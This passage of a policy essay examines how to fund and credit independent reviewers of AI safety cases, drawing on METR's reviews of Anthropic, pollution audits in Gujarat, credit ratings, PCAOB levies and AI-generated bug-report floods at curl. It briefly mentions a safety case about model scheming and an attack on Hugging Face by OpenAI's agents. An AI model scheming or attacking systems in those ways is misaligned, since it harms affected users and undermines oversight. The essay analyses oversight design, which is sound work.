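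### Do other researchers notice refutations?

Schaeffer and colleagues report that a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model) has only 2% as many citations as the paper itself. But the critique appeared in Distill, a respected online journal less visible than the big conferences, and researchers also cite the original for many reasons unrelated to the disputed point. One such pair can't show how much credit critics usually get, and there seems to be no systematic study of the question in machine learning.

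Psychology has better evidence. In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (2022), von Hippel tracked citations to 98 papers from 2008 that other researchers had tried to replicate in a project published in 2015. Failed replications reduced a paper's citations by only 5 to 9% compared with successful ones, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original paper also cited the attempt to replicate it.

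*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) covered psychology, economics and general science journals. It found that after a replication had failed, only 12% of the articles citing the original finding mentioned the failure.

On this evidence, researchers lose few citations when their findings fail, and those who expose the failure gain few. Machine learning could be different, because researchers often build directly on each other's code and may quickly notice when a method doesn't work. Doc2Vec's long run of citations suggests that they don't always notice quickly. Each failure in the psychology project may also have received less attention than a separate refutation would, because the project tested about a hundred papers at once.

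Citations matter less for a critique of a safety claim, because a regulator or a large customer could act on it without citing it. But a critic who wants an academic job still needs hiring committees to value the work, and those committees are more likely to see a citation count than a regulator's private decision.

### METR's public disagreement with Anthropic

METR, the independent evaluator, differs from an academic critic because its influence depends on people trusting its judgement. In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because of its models' limited capabilities rather than its safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its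 methods would detect a higher risk.

A published disagreement like this can make METR's agreement more believable. Suppose a reader thinks a reviewer is equally likely to be rigorous or lenient, and that a rigorous reviewer would criticise half of the safety cases it sees and a lenient one a tenth. With these invented figures, one published criticism raises the probability that the reviewer is rigorous from 50% to 83%. Three endorsements in a row would instead lower it from 50% to about 15%.

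The calculation assumes that reviewers criticise only when they find something wrong. A reviewer who wanted to look tough could add weak criticisms, so readers also need to see the evidence. Cotra argues that publishing the evidence lets outside scientists judge the evaluators and makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. Cotra concedes that METR can't publish everything. When METR investigated an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, it described its methods but didn't release the prompts it used.

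A reviewer can also lose credit by helping a developer fix its argument. After METR criticised Anthropic's February report, it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR therefore published one review of the original report and another that anticipated the changes, and recommended reading the first. Without that review, readers of the improved report might have concluded that METR had found little wrong. A reviewer who corrects a draft privately may do as much good but has no public record of the work.

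### How redaction and access limit a reviewer's reputation

Jurkovic and colleagues described their October review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic redacted nothing from the review. METR had much more access for its November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

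METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of the missing material. Deeper access can make a reviewer's conclusions better informed but harder for others to check.

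METR also depends on developers for access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR isn't independent enough, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time and METR has no legal authority to demand it back. Gyges also points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also questions METR's funding and says its staff of about 35 is far too small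 to watch a company with thousands of employees.

Anthropic's behaviour so far is some evidence that it wouldn't drop a reviewer for being critical. It gave METR closer access five months after METR said in a review that one of Anthropic's reports didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR published the October review five days after Anthropic announced the new access. But METR agreed in both reviews, and in a third in November, that the risk was low. Nobody yet knows how Anthropic would treat a reviewer who said a model was too dangerous to release.

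### What can dissent cost an individual?

An individual critic has more to lose than an organisation, especially if the criticised company is one of the few employers in the field. Suppose a job at an AI company would pay a researcher $200,000 a year more than the alternative, and the researcher would stay for three years. If publishing a refutation lowers the chance of getting that job by three percentage points, the expected cost is $18,000, about six times ERROR's largest bonus.

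These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have reliably measured how often AI companies turn critics away. Publishing refutations could even help critics. Nicholas Carlini is known for breaking other researchers' defences, and one of the resulting papers won a best paper award at ICML in 2018. In 2022, Carlini and two colleagues showed that a proof in an award-winning privacy paper was meaningless because it assumed more than it proved. Anthropic hired Carlini in 2025.

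Carlini's case shows that companies value people who can find technical flaws. It is weaker evidence of how a company would treat a job candidate who had publicly argued that it shouldn't have released a product. The company might admire the candidate's skill and still worry about what they would say after joining. Researchers can't easily find out in advance how a company would react, so some will stay quiet even if it would have welcomed the criticism.

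Critics who already have a secure job can gain from a public dispute. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to Nathan Calvin, who had listed nine ways in which the company's conduct fell short of its stated concern for safety. Amodei defended the company on most of these points but accepted that it could have handled three better. He also wrote that the public benefits from having people whose job is to scrutinise AI companies, as Calvin's is. A doctoral student who found a mistake in an appendix could expect far less attention and would have less protection if the company took offence.

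Reputation is still an attractive reward for sponsors to offer, because it costs them little and a good refutation can help a critic for years. But a critic who finds a flaw in a famous company's safety case will get more attention than one who finds an equally serious flaw in a small developer's. A dramatic failure also attracts more readers than a careful demonstration that the evidence is too weak, and a challenger who spends three months confirming that an argument is sound may struggle to interest anyone. MLRC is unusual in explicitly welcoming confirmations.

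Anonymity would protect critics from retaliation, but they would get no credit for their work. A sponsor could reduce this problem by having the arbiter keep a confidential record of who found each flaw. The critic could publish anonymously and claim the finding later, perhaps after getting a permanent job. In the meantime, the arbiter could privately confirm the critic's findings to a university or a funder. This would work only if the critic trusted the arbiter to keep their name from the developer, and in a small field the developer might guess it anyway.

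## Who should pay the challengers?

Publishing a refutation can help a critic's career, but it doesn't pay for three months of work on a safety case. Whoever funds the work may care what the review concludes. If they also choose the reviewer or can end the contract, they can favor lenient reviewers over strict ones.

The table compares five possible payers as they would usually operate.

| Payer | Who selects the reviewer? | Who can end the contract? | What does the payer want to hear? |
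|---|---|---|---|
| The developer under review | The developer | The developer | That it can release the system |
| An industry levy | The body that collects the money | That body, or the legislature behind it | An accurate answer, preferably without a fight with the industry |
| The state | A government agency | The agency or its political masters | That the public is safe and that AI investment can continue |
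| Donors | Donors pick an organisation, which picks its own staff and subjects | Donors, by not renewing a grant | That the problem they give money for is real and the grant is helping |
| An insurer | The insurer | The insurer | How much it is likely to pay out in claims |

In an issuer-pays arrangement, the party under review chooses and pays its reviewer. The name comes from companies that issue bonds and pay for their own credit ratings. An AI developer sometimes wants its reviewer to find flaws, because hearing about one privately and early can save it trouble later. But it has little reason to hire someone likely to find a flaw that would delay a release.

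Insurers have the best financial reason to want the truth, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. They could require an audit before covering an AI company or a business that relies on its models (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). But an insurer only cares about losses it has to cover. If a policy pays out at most $100 million, a disaster that does $10 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $100 million. So insurers are better suited to fund reviews of everyday failures than of catastrophic ones.

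Even when someone else pays the challengers, the developer still controls its own logs, staff and unreleased models. It can end the review by withdrawing access to them, unless a law requires that access.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on changing who pays comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the experiment with the state's pollution regulator and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

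Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution, and reports to the plant and the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

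But the plants chose and paid the auditors. Plants that reported a payment spent about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely read them.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half of them at random and changed four things:

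1. **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. **A fixed fee from a central pool.** Auditors received 45,000 rupees per plant from money raised for the study. This covered the average cost of the work and a small profit.
3. **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges couldn't compete for the work because they weren't eligible to audit these plants.
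4. **Pay for accuracy, in the second year only.** The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter received 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare the two systems.

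Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler exhaust, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the reported readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. But auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit for particles.

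Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't explain the whole result.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution wasn't statistically significant. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

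The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and many of them were still over the limit afterwards. The regulator saves its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so these plants had the most to fear from an honest report. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. Honest audits of AI developers might have much less effect if nobody could act on them.

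### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Random assignment, the central pool, the higher fixed fee and the back-checks all began together, and the sample was too small to test them one at a time.

Duflo and colleagues have weaker evidence about pay for accuracy, because the bonuses started a year later. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more honest, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors under the old system also reported more accurately after a surprise back-check at one of their plants, which hints that back-checks mattered by themselves.

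Higher pay alone probably wouldn't have worked. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees more than the old average, but taking the measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not taking them. An auditor who had been inventing readings could have continued inventing them and kept the extra money.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the package depends on the others. If plants choose their auditors, an auditor can still win business by being known as lenient, even when someone repeats some of the readings. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can bribe an auditor it didn't choose. A sponsor of AI safety reviews would therefore take a risk by adopting only the cheapest part.

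Paying for accuracy would be the hardest part to copy. Two people who measure smoke from the same boiler should get similar numbers, but two reviewers of a safety case may not agree, and paying them for agreement would teach each to guess what the other will say. Back-checks of a safety review should instead test things a second person can verify, such as whether the reviewer read the logs they cite, ran the tests they describe, and reported every defeater that appears in their notes.

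### Credit ratings before and after issuers paid

A bond rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. The rating agency Moody's began charging borrowers for ratings in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this difference in timing to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

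When only Moody's charged borrowers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Jiang and colleagues found the increase only where the conflict of interest was greatest, on bonds that were expected to bring in higher fees or came from weaker borrowers. This pattern is consistent with S&P trying to please its new customers.

But ratings can rise without getting worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same change and found that agencies paid by borrowers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. The paper interprets the higher ratings as containing more information. One possible reason is that borrowers tell more to an agency they have hired. AI developers may also be more open with a reviewer they chose, so a sponsor that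 takes this choice away should make sure the reviewer still gets the evidence.

Charging investors for ratings creates a different bias. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which people's ratings leaned towards whatever suited the paying client's investments, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. Customers of AI companies might also prefer certain findings if they paid for reviews. For example, a business that had built its products on a model might not want to hear that the model was unsafe.

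The evidence from the 1970s is about ordinary corporate bonds, but the worst rating failures came later, with securities built from home loans. According to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025), S&P and Moody's settled with the US government for contributing to the financial crisis by inflating their ratings of these securities.

Later reforms mostly kept the issuer-pays system. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to charge up front, which made it harder for a borrower to pay only for a rating it liked. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services that agencies could sell to companies they rated. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

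The finance researchers Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found no evidence that Dodd-Frank had made corporate bond ratings more accurate. After the law passed, rating agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings. They may have been protecting themselves from blame. A reviewer of AI systems could do the same by calling every system dangerous.

### The levy behind American audits

American company audits combine issuer-pays with a levy. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set standards for auditors, inspect their work and punish bad practice. Public companies pay most of the board's costs through a compulsory annual charge, roughly in proportion to their value on the stock market:

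company's charge = total charge on companies × company's market value ÷ market value of all paying companies

A company that accounts for 1% of the total value pays 1% of the bill. Very small companies pay nothing, and brokers and dealers pay a separate share. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government regulator, approves the budget each year. No company can reduce its charge by threatening to take its business elsewhere.

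The levy pays for the inspectors, but each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. Congress considered forcing companies to change auditors regularly, and three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission spoke in favour, but the final law didn't require it. Compared with the Gujarat experiment, the United States added back-checks but not random assignment or a central pool.

There is some evidence that the inspections helped. The accounting researchers Gipper, Leuz and Maffett found that investors responded more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after the board began overseeing their auditors. This suggests that investors trusted the figures more, but it doesn't directly show that auditors caught more errors.

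*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and more than 30 co-authors, is more critical of the American system. It says that after these reforms, financial auditing still suffers from conflicts of interest and from auditors who follow procedures without noticing larger problems. It also warns against auditors earning most of their revenue from a few big clients, as happened before Enron collapsed.

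Auditors of AI developers can hardly avoid depending heavily on individual clients, because there are few developers to audit. Other industries often consider an auditor's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor that worked only for five AI developers, and earned the same from each, would get 20% of its income from each one. Paying auditors from a levy would end their dependence on individual developers, but they would then depend on the levy body for all their income. That body should have to give public reasons for dropping an auditor.

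### How AI reviewers get their money now

METR relies mostly on donations, from donors including foundations, wealthy individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute. It also earns a small amount by advising the European Union's AI Office. It doesn't accept money from AI companies, or donations made or directed by people who work at the leading ones. But it uses a significant amount of free model access from developers, which it would otherwise have to buy.

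METR used to be less strict about funding. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, a fundraising post, METR's founder said it would accept donations from AI company employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half its funding. The post also said METR needed so much money because it had to hire people who could work for the companies it reviews, where pay was rising fast.

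METR seems to have had little trouble raising money under stricter rules. In August 2026, it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, charges market rates but refuses any payment that depends on the result, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*. Apollo also refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation.

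In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to a public purpose as well as to its owners. It also set up a separate team to sell safety products, starting with software for monitoring AI agents. If a developer bought that software, Apollo could end up reviewing a safety case that relied on its own product. Financial regulators limit the other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit, to prevent similar conflicts of interest.

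FAR.AI, a research non-profit, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges the companies it works with because free work would subsidise them. This is a fair point against using charity to give developers free reviews, since those with billions of dollars can afford to pay. A levy would make them pay without letting them choose their reviewers.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage founded in January 2026, promotes audits and works on standards for them but doesn't carry them out. At its launch it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to cover two years, Kahn reports. Its funders included charitable foundations, investors and an AI insurance company that hopes to use audits to check whether its customers meet its standards. TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026) adds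 that AVERI had received credits to use six developers' models but avoids taking cash from them.

AVERI and METR disagree about whether to accept donations from AI company employees. AVERI has taken donations from current and former staff of leading AI companies, as long as they weren't executives. Brundage sees these donors as people who know the industry's secrets and want more accountability. That may well be true of those who gave to AVERI, but many AI company employees own shares in their employer, and a damaging review could reduce the value of those shares.

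Refusing such donations may come to mean giving up more money. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* describes very highly paid AI company employees who have pledged to give away much of their pay. An organisation that refuses their donations may still receive the same money through a foundation or a pooled fund, unless it asks where the money came from.

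Donors with no connection to AI companies can also create a conflict of interest. A foundation that gives because it fears a catastrophe may be more likely to renew a grant after an alarming report than after a reassuring one. METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that certain risks were low, so its donors evidently tolerate some reassuring findings. A reviewer would be safer with many donors who disagree with each other than with a single large one. Donors would also help by committing money for several years and agreeing not to see findings before publication.

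Taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute in Britain and its American counterpart, CAISI, so neither depends on fees or donations. Both have tested models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* questions whether governments can do most of the work, because they struggle to hire enough specialists and to keep up with the technology. It also raises the concern of giving one institution too much power over AI, and favors private auditors under public supervision.

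These objections are weaker if the state pays for reviews but doesn't do them all itself. The AI Security Institute's support for METR is one example. But a government has its own interest in what reviewers find if it wants AI companies to build data centres in its country or uses their models in its armed forces. Ministers who can cut a reviewer's budget can influence its findings without telling it what to write.

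### Illinois will let developers choose their auditors

From January 2028, Illinois's law SB 315 will require each large AI developer to hire and pay an outside auditor every year. The auditor will check whether the developer complies with the law's rules on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor's report must describe how far the developer complied and make recommendations.

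Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the developer chooses and pays the auditor but can't make any payment depend on the result, and that neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must also show competence, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as competence in the safety of the most advanced models.

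The ban on paying for a particular result is sensible, but it doesn't solve the main problem, which is that a developer can pay the full fee for a critical audit and hire a friendlier auditor the next year. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes the same objection to relying on such bans. Gujarat's old rules limited how long a firm could audit the same plant and threatened to ban dishonest auditors, yet auditors still falsely reported compliance in more than a quarter of the readings. Illinois shouldn't count on AI auditors being more careful, though they may be, since they have reputations to protect and more people will read their work.

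Checking compliance is also narrower than checking safety. A developer might follow its framework exactly and still publish a safety case with a serious defeater, and an auditor who checked only compliance would have no duty to look for it.

As of December 2026, no law seems to have created a levy on AI developers to pay for safety reviews. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends moving towards payment that doesn't come directly from the company under audit, with progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Its two highest levels of assurance require reviewers to be nearly certain of their conclusions. Even the lower of the two requires the money to come from someone other than the company, and the paper describes that level as very difficult to reach today.

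### What would a levy cost?

Suppose that five developers pay for 20 reviews a year, and that each review takes four person-months (80 working days), about as much work as the 2026 review of DeepMind's safety case. At the earlier rate of $1,500 a day, one review costs $120,000. A second team back-checks 20% of the reviews, as in Gujarat, spending 20 days on each of the four. The cost of running the scheme is a guess.

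| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 20 reviews of 80 days each | $2,400,000 |
| Back-checks | 4 back-checks of 20 days each | $120,000 |
| Running the scheme | Staff, secure access to evidence, and settling disputes | $480,000 |
| Total | | $3,000,000 |

If the developers split the bill equally, each pays $600,000 a year. If they pay in proportion to revenue, as American companies pay in proportion to market value, a developer with 40% of the group's revenue pays $1.2 million and one with 2% pays $60,000. If their combined revenue were $100 billion, each developer would pay $30 per $1 million of revenue.

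Charging by revenue seems fairer to small developers, although the largest developer might expect more influence for paying more. Charging for each review would be worse, because a developer could save money by publishing fewer safety cases.

The estimate could easily be too low. *Frontier AI Auditing* roughly estimates that the lightest kind of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and the next level $1 million or more. Twenty audits a year at $1 million each, split equally, would cost each developer $4 million a year before back-checks and administration, which is still small for a company with billions in revenue. The commitments METR raised in six months would pay for the cheaper scheme for more than 20 years.

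Finding the reviewers may be harder than finding the money. The reviews and back-checks in the example take 84 person-months a year, or about seven people working full time. But random assignment only works if several qualified teams are available for each draw. If only one team understands a biological safety case and has no ties to the developer, everyone knows in advance who will review it. The levy body might have to use some of its first budgets to train reviewers and to pay teams to stay available between reviews, so they don't need to sell services to the developers.

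## How can a scheme avoid inflated and trivial objections?

Even if a levy paid for reviewers, few people would be qualified to judge objections to a safety case. Challengers who send weak or exaggerated objections to earn bounties waste these reviewers' time. The fullest record of this problem comes from curl, a free program maintained by a small team. Other software uses it to transfer data over the internet, and it runs on billions of phones, cars and servers.

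### The end of curl's bounty

Curl began paying for security flaws in April 2019. In *curl bug-bounty stats*, Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, wrote that it received 477 reports in the bounty's first five and a half years. The team confirmed 73 of them, just over 15%, as real vulnerabilities. Another 92 described genuine bugs that didn't affect security, and 311 described no bug at all.

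The junk reports did little harm at first, because the team could usually dismiss one within minutes. Stenberg worried more about bad reports that looked good, since a long, well-argued one could take a lot of work to refute.

AI made that kind of report easy to write. According to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), only about 5% of the year's reports had turned out to be real by early July 2025. About 20% were "AI slop", meaning output that nobody had checked, and Stenberg suspected AI in many others. Three or four of the seven team members each spent half an hour to three hours on every report, and some of them had only about three hours a week for curl. That is at least an hour and a half of work per report, or at least 30 hours for each real flaw.

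*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a talk in which Stenberg showed one of these reports. It claimed a new kind of attack, included a fake log from a debugging tool, and attributed the flaw to a function that doesn't exist in curl. Stenberg thought every report claimed to be critical because rewards ran from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one.

Stenberg tried several filters. A form asking reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. People he banned could open a new account the next day. Publicly shaming them helped a little. By then he thought only one report in 20 or 30 was real.

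Curl stopped paying bug bounties at the end of January 2026. According to its new documentation, quoted in Neowin's *Beloved tool, cURL is shutting down its bug bounty over AI slop*, bounties give people "too strong incentives" to invent problems.

### Did ending the payments stop the junk?

In late April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that slop had stopped being a problem in March. The share of valid reports had returned to 15 or 16%, although reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025 and almost all of them involved AI.

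Removing the money seems to have worked, but two other things changed in the same months. First, curl left HackerOne for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on the day it stopped paying. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* wrote that reports had fallen since then, that the move might explain the drop, and that slop was already reaching the new inbox. Curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards, after deciding that leaving had been a mistake (Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*).

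AI tools were also getting better. In December 2025, while curl still paid bounties, it was preparing to announce three vulnerabilities, all found by people using AI, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*. In the spring, developers from more than 20 other projects told Stenberg they too were getting more and better reports. These projects included Firefox, whose maker has long paid bounties. Someone at Stenberg's talk said their project had never offered a bounty but had still seen a 600% rise in bad reports.

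However, other paid bounties were still attracting junk reports at about the time that curl's disappeared, so ending the payments may well have helped curl. The bounty platform Bugcrowd received more than four times its usual number of submissions during three weeks in March, most of them false or poor, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April because of low-quality reports. Curl's experience can't show how much ending the payments helped, but a platform could measure the effect by suspending rewards at a random half of its programmes.

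Curl doesn't seem to have lost many good reporters, perhaps because AI has made searching easy and finders still get public credit. A challenger who needs thirteen days to examine a safety case is less likely to do it for credit alone.

Exaggeration can also happen without a bounty. In November 2026, a free scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg writes that the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. He thought the reports were good but labelled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. Curl had recently raised its standard for the lowest level of severity, so some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. The share of reports judged valid depends partly on how strict the arbiter is, so sponsors should be careful when comparing rates between schemes or years.

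### Google and GitHub change their rules

Google tried asking for better evidence before it suspended payments. In March 2026, it said its bounty for open-source software would require stronger proof, such as a reproduction in its automated testing service, because many AI-written reports described impossible or harmless bugs (CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026)). On October 1, Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products.

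In a post on X that day, which The Hacker News quotes, Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". It gave no figures in the post and didn't say whether people had used AI to produce the submissions. Google still accepts reports that someone has tampered with its software supply chain, and it has promised an update in early 2027, according to the programme's rules. It still supports bounties in general, having paid a record $17.1 million in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

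GitHub (2026) kept its bounty open but divided it in two from July 27. The table shows what it pays for each flaw.

| Severity | Open to anyone | By invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

People qualify for GitHub's better-paid programme by finding one critical flaw, two high, four medium or seven low. Newcomers to the public programme can send up to four reports while they establish a record. GitHub wants people to earn more by "submitting better" rather than by submitting more, but letting them qualify with seven low-severity flaws partly defeats this aim. Someone who does so earns $1,750 for the seven, then four times the previous rate for the eighth.

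GitHub had already begun to require a working demonstration of harm. It had also begun to give branded merchandise instead of cash for reports that lead to a fix but describe a low-risk flaw. It welcomes the use of AI as long as a person has checked the result. This rule is more practical than a ban on AI because a company can test a demonstration but can't reliably tell whether AI wrote a report.

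### Why do reviewers reject reports?

Companies sometimes reject accurate reports. *From Reviewers' Lens* examined 9,942 reports that HackerOne had made public, including 1,400 that companies had rejected. The researchers classified the reasons for rejection for the most common type of flaw, which involves leaked information. Some reports were spam or described something nobody could reproduce. Others were accurate, but the company had designed the product that way, the fault lay in another firm's software, or the harm was too small to act on.

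Companies differ in how they judge a report's relevance and severity. For example, two people reported the same weakness to different organisations, with almost the same demonstration. One organisation fixed it and paid the reporter, while the other decided that it caused no real harm. The reporter who was paid had a reputation score of 8,342 on HackerOne, and the other had 44.

The researchers found 259 pairs of similar reports with different outcomes. The reporter with the higher reputation did better in 155 pairs and worse in 66, and in the rest the two reporters had equal reputations. This is only weak evidence of favouritism, because experienced reporters may explain the harm more clearly and a successful report itself raises its author's reputation.

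### Safety arguments are more exposed than software

Stenberg complains that curl's options can be combined in almost infinitely many ways. AI tools try combinations that no real user would, and the people running the tools report each oddity as a vulnerability.

A challenger can raise many objections to a safety case without reading its argument. DeepMind's case about scheming relied on sixteen tests. For each one, a challenger could ask whether the model would have done better in another language, with more time or with different tools. Ten stock questions like these would produce 160 objections. A few might be right, so the arbiter couldn't dismiss them all.

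The arbiter also can't run an objection to check whether it is invented, as an engineer can with a reported attack. A language model can write a fluent objection that a test might not represent real use, and it will look much the same whether or not anyone has thought about the test.

Challengers and reviewers may also disagree about how severe a flaw is. Stenberg says reporters normally consider a flaw several degrees worse than his team at curl does, even though curl has only four severity levels and both sides can usually see what the flaw does. With a safety argument, the two sides may agree that an objection is correct but disagree about whether it changes the conclusion.

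Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many AI-written defeaters to an AI safety case an expert panel would accept. The nearest figures come from checks of scientific papers and code, where the reviewer can compare a text with something definite. A sponsor could find out fairly cheaply by mixing AI-written defeaters with the 20 from the review of DeepMind's case, hiding who wrote them, and asking a panel to grade them all.

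### When most of the reports are good

AI also finds serious flaws that people have missed. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher using the company's scanner reported the first high-severity vulnerability in curl since 2023. It could let a malicious server run code on a user's computer, although Stenberg thought a successful attack unlikely. By May 2026, AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl in less than a year. In *ignore the slop* and earlier posts, Stenberg argues that curl can't ignore real vulnerabilities, regardless of how people found them.

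Better reports didn't reduce the team's work. In May, curl was receiving more than one report a day. If 15% were valid, the team would find about one real vulnerability a week and have six other reports to assess. Stenberg was spending almost all his time on reports and worried about his colleagues' health. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July, and some felt relieved within days.

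A panel judging safety arguments could reach this point with far fewer reports. Suppose three panel members each spend half a day on an objection and cost $1,500 a day. Each objection then costs $2,250 to judge. If 15% of objections are valid, the sponsor pays $15,000 in judging costs for every defeater the panel accepts. If only 5% are valid, it pays $45,000. With a bounty of $5,000, most of the budget should go to the panel.

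### What do the filters cost?

Paying for objections according to how much they change the conclusion removes most of the profit from trivial ones, but gives challengers more reason to overstate severity. To counter this, the panel can grade objections without seeing the challenger's own rating. It could also refuse to pay for a trivial flaw that the challenger called fatal, as long as challengers who aren't sure can leave the rating blank. Challengers will still tend to neglect whatever the scheme doesn't pay for, as the multitask model predicts.

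A cap of, say, three objections per person makes challengers choose their best ones. Someone who has found five real flaws would have to withhold two, so the scheme should let challengers submit another objection each time the panel accepts one. Caps are useless if people can enter under several names, but checking identities to prevent this makes it harder to protect anonymous critics.

**Invitations** reduce the workload most, but they miss flaws that uninvited people would have found. In the first five and a half years of curl's bounty, the five most successful people earned 44 of the 69 rewards. Even if curl had known in advance who they would be, inviting only them would have missed the other 25 flaws. In practice it would have missed more, because most of its reports come from people who have never sent one before.

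Admitting challengers by track record is fairer than inviting them, but almost nobody has a record of challenging safety cases yet. A sponsor could count published critiques, accepted reports of software flaws or a good trial review of an old safety case. The sponsor should use this record to decide who may submit challenges, but the panel shouldn't consider it when ruling on them.

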